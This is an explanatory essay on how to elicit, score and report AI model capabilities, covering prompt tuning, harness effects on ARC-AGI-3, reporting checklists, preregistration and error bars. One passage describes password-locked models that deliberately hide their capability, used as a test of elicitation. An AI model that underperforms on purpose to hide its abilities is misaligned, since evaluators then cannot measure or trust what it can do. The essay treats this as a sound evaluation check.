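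Repairs during the test can also leak information. METR treats ambiguous instructions as a bug in the task. By that standard, an evaluator who sees the model mislabel conditional offers could add the missing rule to the prompt and run the test again. But if the rule came from the test labels, the evaluator has used the test set as a second development set. Fixing a crashed program carries much less of this risk.

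METR also included checks on the evaluators. If the model scores much higher on the development tasks than on the test, the setup may have overfitted, which is the selection bias that a fresh test set reveals. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to prove that none exists, because another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works.

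A more direct check uses a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. If the locked model scores the same in the evaluation as it would without the lock, the elicitation has uncovered the hidden ability. METR suggested this as an optional test, but it had not yet run a full evaluation by its own method or confirmed that the kinds of failure behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

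*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also argues for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The institute says research has found gains from elicitation comparable to using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training. The techniques it lists include giving the model tools, picking the best of several answers and having copies of a model debate each other, so this range isn't an estimate of the gain from better wording alone.

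According to the institute, elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Its checklist for researchers includes setting a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and avoiding data leakage, and its teams share both negative and positive results. The institute also relates the amount of elicitation to the technical skill, expertise and computing power of different kinds of malicious user. This comparison seems more informative than a single peak score, because an ability that only a specialist team can bring out poses a different risk from one that appears after a simple request.

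### When some models get more help than others

Strong elicitation becomes a problem when people use results from a safety evaluation to compare models. A company launching a model has a strong incentive to find the setup in which that model performs best, and much less incentive to do the same for a competitor's model. The tuned score then appears beside an untuned one, and readers may mistake the model's best performance for its usual performance.

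Leaderboards often give every model the same fixed prompt so that none benefits from more tuning than the others. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this understates models' performance and changes their ranking, using HELM, an established framework for comparing language models. HELM's creators chose simple, generic prompts because they didn't want models to depend on special phrases. The standard prompt in the experiment had no examples and didn't ask for reasoning.

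Aali and colleagues compared this prompt with four alternatives on six models and seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice or short reasoning tasks:

- **New layout:** the same instruction in DSPy's format, without examples.
- **Reasoning:** the same format, with a request to reason step by step.
- **Example search:** reasoning plus up to three examples, chosen by testing random sets.
- **Full search:** reasoning plus a search over both the instructions and the examples.

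The two searches used only training data and never saw the test questions. Accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven benchmarks, was as follows:

| Model | HELM prompt | Reasoning | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
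| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

With the best method for each model, the average gain was about 6 points. Nearly all of it came from asking the models to reason, since the new layout alone added 0.9 points and the searches added almost nothing beyond what reasoning did. So the fixed prompt understated the performance of most of the models, mainly because it had them answer immediately. This also explains why o3 Mini gained least. It was the only reasoning model of the six, so HELM's prompt in effect compared one model that reasoned with five that mostly didn't.

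The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt instead of the fixed one. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the fixed prompt and trailed it by 2.2 with the best ones, but either gap could be due to chance. Cases where a large lead disappeared are stronger evidence that the prompt affects the comparison. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations based on patient notes, o3 Mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% with the fixed prompt, but the two were practically level at 34.7% and 35.3% with the best ones. Qwen3 4B trailed Llama 3.3 70B by 20 points on MMLU-Pro with the fixed prompt and drew level with the best ones, though it is about 18 times smaller. Better prompts can also widen a gap, as on GPQA, where o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points.

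The 6-point average is a poor guide to ordinary text classification. Medec, the closest of the seven benchmarks to that task, tests whether models can find errors in clinical notes. Reasoning raised the average score on Medec by only 1.4 points, compared with 10 points on the calculation benchmark, and nearly all of the Medec gain came from Llama 3.3 70B. On MMLU-Pro, the full search lowered Llama's score from 64.7% to 56.5%, perhaps because it had only 35 questions for building prompts and 35 for choosing between them.

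Tuned and untuned scores are easy to mix, as one comparison by Aali and colleagues shows. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Qwen3 4B rose from 65.4% to 78.8% with the full search. They compare this with scores from HELM's public leaderboard, such as 78.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81.7% for GPT-4o. They correctly conclude that a better prompt can make a small model look more competitive. But the larger models didn't get the same search, so the comparison can't show that the small model has caught up. Aali and colleagues also warn that leaderboards encourage gaming if they don't standardise the prompts or disclose how much searching went into a score.

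### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The same problem now affects some of the most closely watched scores in AI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. These games aren't a classification task, and the gap of about 30 points comes from the test setup rather than from few-shot examples.

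*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report on the preceding model by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on its earlier work.

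GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapted harness, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", while with the standard harness its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% shows that the model can master these games when the software preserves its reasoning. The score may also reflect ordinary use, at least by programmers, because the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can switch on. It doesn't show how the model would do when the software discards its reasoning.

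GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% is the figure to use for comparing models under the same minimal conditions. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under those conditions and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Claude's 81.2% would therefore put the wrong model first for this purpose. With adapted setups, Gemini scored 97.5%, which narrowed its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra from 20.5 points to 2.5, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a gap. Neither of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores shows how much its results would vary if someone repeated the test.

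People disagree about whether the standard harness is fair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that the harness had hidden the ability of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores exclude company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

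Both sides have a point, because they want to know different things. A shared interface tests every model under the same conditions, but a model that relies on its stored reasoning loses more when the software discards it. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with the minimal interface. It now reports both scores with clear labels, which seems the best solution.

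Some news coverage of GPT-6 Astra mixed results from different setups. A widely repeated comparison put its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 99.9% came from the adapted harness and the 7.8% from the standard one. The technology news site TNW points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Comparing the models at their best would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score with retained reasoning, which OpenAI had already shown was much higher than 7.8%.

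Companies other than the model's developer can also build a better harness. TNW reports that with one built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. The model could clearly do better than 30.2%, but the higher result measures the model and Nvidia's software together. Someone who uses Claude Opus 5 without that software shouldn't expect the same performance.

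Even the best benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary prompts. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wants. Mowshowitz also writes that the model is most useful to people who know how to draw out its intelligence, and that most user feedback was negative. These are impressions rather than measurements. Checking them would require testing the model on requests written by ordinary users, without tuning the wording to suit the model.

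## What an evaluation report should state

A score from a few-shot classifier needs more explanation than ARC Prize's two labelled scores, because it depends on more choices by the evaluator. The ways such a score can mislead show what to disclose:

| How the score can mislead | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, or reasoning is on for one model and off for another | Exact model version, provider, dates of the runs, temperature, reasoning setting and output limit |
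| Another template or order of examples gives a different result | The full prompt, with the examples in order, or the pool and search rule if examples change with each item |
| The best of many prompts had some luck | Every variant tried, its development score and the rule for choosing |
| "Eight-shot" hides hundreds of labels | Labelled items in the example pool, the development set and the test set |
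| Voting, or counting any correct attempt, raises the score | Samples per item and how the evaluator combined them |
| The parser rejects valid answers | The scoring method, the parser's code and the result of a check by hand |
| Dropping refusals raises accuracy | Numbers of refusals and unreadable outputs, and how the score counts them |
| The test items are easier than real ones, or have a different mix of classes | Where the items came from, the size of each class and any items removed |

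The prompt should be available as a file, with its spaces and line breaks intact. A description such as "a standard eight-shot prompt" does not give readers enough detail to reproduce the prompt exactly, and even a missing colon can change the score.

The count of variants should include every one whose score the evaluator looked at, even if it only added a comma or was abandoned after one bad run. The count is most useful when there is no fresh test set, because readers can use it to estimate how much of the best variant's score is due to luck.

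A report should state how many items the model refused to label and how many answers the parser couldn't read, because these can change the reported accuracy. Suppose a model labels 425 of 500 messages correctly, refuses to label 15 and gives 10 answers that the parser can't read. Its accuracy is 85.0% if these 25 count as errors and 89.5% if the evaluator leaves them out. Either figure can be useful, but a reader needs the counts to convert one into the other. The report should also give the counts for each class, because refusals that fall mostly on toxic comments will distort an estimate of how common those comments are.

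### What the guidance asks for

Three documents from 2025 and 2026 cover much of this list, and all are voluntary. One is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST, the US government's standards institute, released on 30 January 2026 and took comments on until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents the practices as preliminary. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. In November it invited comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

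The AI 800-2 draft advises evaluators to document test settings and discusses how sensitive results are to the prompt. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it also recommends considering item-level results alongside averages and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, adds that evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what the benchmark covers.

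The Princeton researchers want stronger rules than the draft, which treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would make repeated runs and reworded prompts a basic part of the protocol. They argue that one model can always fail on the same items, which a user can learn to check, while another with the same accuracy fails on different items each time. They base this on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, mostly concerning agents that carry out multi-step tasks. A classifier that writes one word has fewer chances to make an error, so it may need fewer than the five runs per task they used. Their case for testing reworded prompts applies more directly to classifiers.

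In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations built. The Network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance builds on NIST's draft and has more detailed advice on elicitation. Evaluators should record every change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, along with the settings they tried and dropped. They should also report the reasoning setting, the provider and any active safeguards, and explain how they combined repeated answers. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision.

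The network also tells evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a rule of thumb, it suggests 2 to 5 items for free experimentation, 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, but notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. These proportions are poor for a small classification project. With 600 labelled texts, they would leave 120 to 180 for the test, and a score of 85% would have a margin of 5 to 6 points either way. Since Li and colleagues found little benefit from tuning on more than about 250 items, many of the labels beyond that number would be more useful in the test set.

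Scoring should always be the same for all models, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The report should then include a full record of the prompt changes, because otherwise readers can't tell whether one model got more help.

The third document, *STREAM (ChemBio)* by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. It covers only tests of chemical and biological capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. According to its section on elicitation, a report should give the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test and enough detail on the elicitation techniques. Another section lists a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions. A report can meet every criterion and still describe a bad test, because the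 criteria cover only the reporting, and readers have to judge the quality of the test themselves. Most of the criteria would suit an ordinary classifier too, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the checklist to extend easily to other subjects.

The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to an obligation, because, as the network notes, it requires model evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. But the code applies only to the developers that signed it, so a researcher who publishes a few-shot classifier has no such duty.

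### What published reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three model reports against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. Two analysts independently graded the reporting for most of the tests. The developers' safety teams then had a chance to object.

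Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in full or in part, by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. None of the three gave full details of how the developer had elicited the model's performance. No single test was documented nearly as well as the reports' best practices combined. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on its best-documented test, and Gemini's met at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues see easy improvements, because developers could copy what their competitors already disclose. The reports predate STREAM, so the results describe reporting habits at the time, not a failure to follow the checklist.

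In one of their cases, an easier test format hid one model's advantage over another. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer per question in a virology test, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's creators later ran both models in a harder format, which requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The o3 report named the format it used, but readers couldn't have known what difference this made without a result from the other one.

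*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) had combined about 102,000 public benchmark results by June 2026, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum output length from 95.6%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

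These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. Reuel and colleagues took their data from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions, so they may have missed settings printed in a paper's appendix. A missing temperature isn't always an omission, since some models, such as GPT-5, have no temperature setting. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but much of that documentation comes from separate benchmark descriptions, which they had for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

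The check was lenient with ordinary benchmarks, where a record passed if it gave the temperature and the output limit, even if it left out the prompt. Far fewer than 3.5% of results may therefore come with everything a reader needs to repeat them.

Missing settings matter most when scores disagree. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported a score for the same model and metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The prompt, the parser, the model version or chance could cause such a difference, and readers cannot tell which without the settings.

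### Registering the plan before the test

Evaluators may forget some of the variants they tried, or leave some out to make the score look better. Researchers in medicine and psychology also left out unfavorable results, and many journals and regulators in those fields now require or encourage preregistration. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose the same for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*. The evaluator sets the goals, then the design and the detailed plan, and registers all three before running the test. The evaluator can make changes later but must list and justify them in the final report.

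Nobody knows the best prompt in advance, but the plan can specify how the evaluator will search for it. For the promise classifier, the evaluator might plan to compare 20 prompts on 250 development messages, keep the most accurate, run it once on 500 test messages and count refusals as errors. If the result is disappointing and the evaluator tests a second prompt on the same 500 messages, readers will know to discount the second test because it departs from the plan.

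Model calls are quick and private, though, so someone could run the whole test before preregistering the plan. An outside body could prevent this by holding the test set and releasing it only after registration. Preregistration is still rare, at least in public records. The preregistration link field was empty for every benchmark that Reuel and colleagues covered, though this may partly reflect how they collected the data.

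### Error bars for items and prompts

A score also needs a margin of error, and the right margin depends on what the score is supposed to describe. Suppose a classifier gets 85% of 500 test items right, and that accuracy across ten ordinary prompts has a standard deviation of 2 points. Treating the luck of the items and the luck of the prompt as independent, their variances add up:

| What the 85% describes | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
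|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| The average prompt, estimated from ten | √(1.6² + 2²/10) = 1.7 | ±3.4 |
| A single new prompt | √(1.6² + 2²) = 2.6 | ±5.0 |

In the first row, the prompt never changes, so only the choice of items can make the score too high or too low. In the second, the evaluator has averaged over ten prompts, which removes most of the luck of the prompt but not the luck of the items, because all ten prompts share the same 500. The last row is for a user who will write one new prompt. (It treats the average as known. Allowing for the fact that it comes from only ten prompts gives ±5.2.)

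Testing more items can't make up for testing only one prompt. With 50,000 items, the margin in the first row would shrink to 0.3 points, but the margin for a new prompt would still be 3.9. The ten prompts also have to resemble those that users will write. Ten paraphrases by one person will probably vary less than prompts by ten people.

The wider margins tend to be conservative because some of the 2-point variation comes from the chance selection of items. Even equally good prompts will score slightly differently on a sample of 500. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the average prompt falls from ±3.4 to about ±2.5. Calculating this requires item-level results for every prompt.

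*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general method for this kind of problem and separates two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. If a classifier gives each of the 500 items the same label on every run, its benchmark accuracy is 85% with no sampling error. The ±3.1 points apply to its generalized accuracy, which is usually what readers care about.

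To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a mixed model, a type of regression that treats the test questions as a sample from a larger population. A simple version is

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

The evaluator runs each question several times, and the regression estimates the model's ability, the difficulty of each question and how widely the difficulties vary. The repeated runs also let the regression separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which it can't do with a single run per question.

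NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, illustrates the split with two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. The questions about logical arguments were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. Repeating the same table questions would therefore give a similar score, while a new set might give a rather different one.

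This split has no separate part for the prompt, but an evaluator who has run several prompts can add one:

log-odds = ability − difficulty of the question + effect of the prompt

The regression then estimates how much the prompt effects vary, as it does for the questions. In tests on 22 models and three benchmarks, Keller and colleagues' method often gave narrower margins than simple averages. It depends on more assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed, so a report that uses it should state them. For a classifier with one test set and ten prompts, the simple calculation in the table will often be enough.

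Overlapping margins of error are also a poor test of whether one model is better than another when both have answered the same items. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 right may be no better, because the intervals overlap. That is correct for 100 questions, but a larger shared test can give a different result. Suppose the models score 83% and 87% on the same 500 items, and only one model is right on 50 of them. If that is the second model on 35 items and the first on 15, the difference is significant (p is below 0.01), even though the intervals still overlap. This calculation requires item-level results.

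### One result, reported two ways

An overstated report of a few-shot classifier might consist of one sentence (the figures are invented):

> With only eight examples, Model X detects promises with 89% accuracy.

A proper report of the same experiment would take a paragraph:

> We tested Model X (version of 3 November 2026, through its developer's interface, on 10 November) at temperature 0 with reasoning off, taking one answer per message. The prompt has a definition and eight examples from a pool of 100 labelled messages. We chose this prompt from 20 by accuracy on 250 other messages. The model correctly labelled 425 of 500 test messages drawn at random from the same game (85.0%, ±3.1 points): 164 of the 200 promises and 261 of the 300 non-promises. We count 15 refusals and 10 unreadable answers as errors. Ten prompts by colleagues who had not seen the data averaged 81.0% on the same test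 messages, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. We did not test other games. The appendix contains all the prompts and their scores, the parser and the item-level results.

The 89% in the short version is correctly calculated, but it covers only the 475 messages that got a readable answer. The phrase "only eight examples" also leaves out the use of 850 labelled messages, including the test set. The longer version is more useful to readers with different aims. Someone who copies the tuned prompt can expect about 85% accuracy on similar messages, while someone who writes a new one should expect closer to 81%. A researcher studying how common promises are can use the two class counts to correct the measured share. Of the four claims about a model, the paragraph supports the first, that some prompt works, and gives some evidence on ordinary prompts. It reports no repeated runs to show reliability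 and no second model for comparison.

### Cost, leaked tests and security

Most of this list takes little extra work, because the evaluator already has the prompts, settings and raw outputs and only needs to save them. The main expense is testing extra prompts, because running ten prompts on 500 items takes 5,000 model calls instead of 500. The bill is seldom large for short messages, but it can be for long documents or a model that reasons at length.

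A cheaper design is to divide the items among the prompts. If each of the ten prompts labels a different 50 of the 500 items, chosen at random, the total is still 500 calls, and the margin for the average prompt is still about ±3.4 points. The evaluator no longer gets a precise score for each prompt, because the margin on 50 items is about ±10 points, and can't see which items change label when the wording changes. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a small team. The network does not settle whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportional to a system's risks and likely impact, so someone sorting chat messages would have to disclose less than a company releasing a frontier model.

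Leakage is a more serious objection. Once test items are public, later models may train on them, which makes high scores much less informative. ISED recommends keeping part of the test set private, but warns that withholding a small part may not be enough, because developers can generate new training data that resembles the published items. But little in the table above requires publishing the test items. A fixed prompt's examples should come from a separate pool, so printing them reveals nothing about the test. Item-level results can identify items by number instead of printing their texts. Readers need some idea of the material, but Reed and colleagues argue that a single example conveys a lot while the rest stays private.

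Keeping test items private makes errors in the human labels harder to find. An independent body that holds the full set could check a sample of the labels and rerun the classifier if someone doubted the score.

The security objection applies mainly to tests of dangerous abilities. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon is itself dangerous, and so are some of the correct answers. In these cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. Readers then have to trust the third party, but they don't have to rely on the developer alone.

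If a website publishes the exact prompt of its hate-speech filter, people can test messages against it until one gets through. The site could reasonably keep the prompt private and share it with an outside auditor. It could still publish how many prompts it tried, how many labelled comments it used, the refusals and the error rates for each class, since none of these would help anyone evade the filter.
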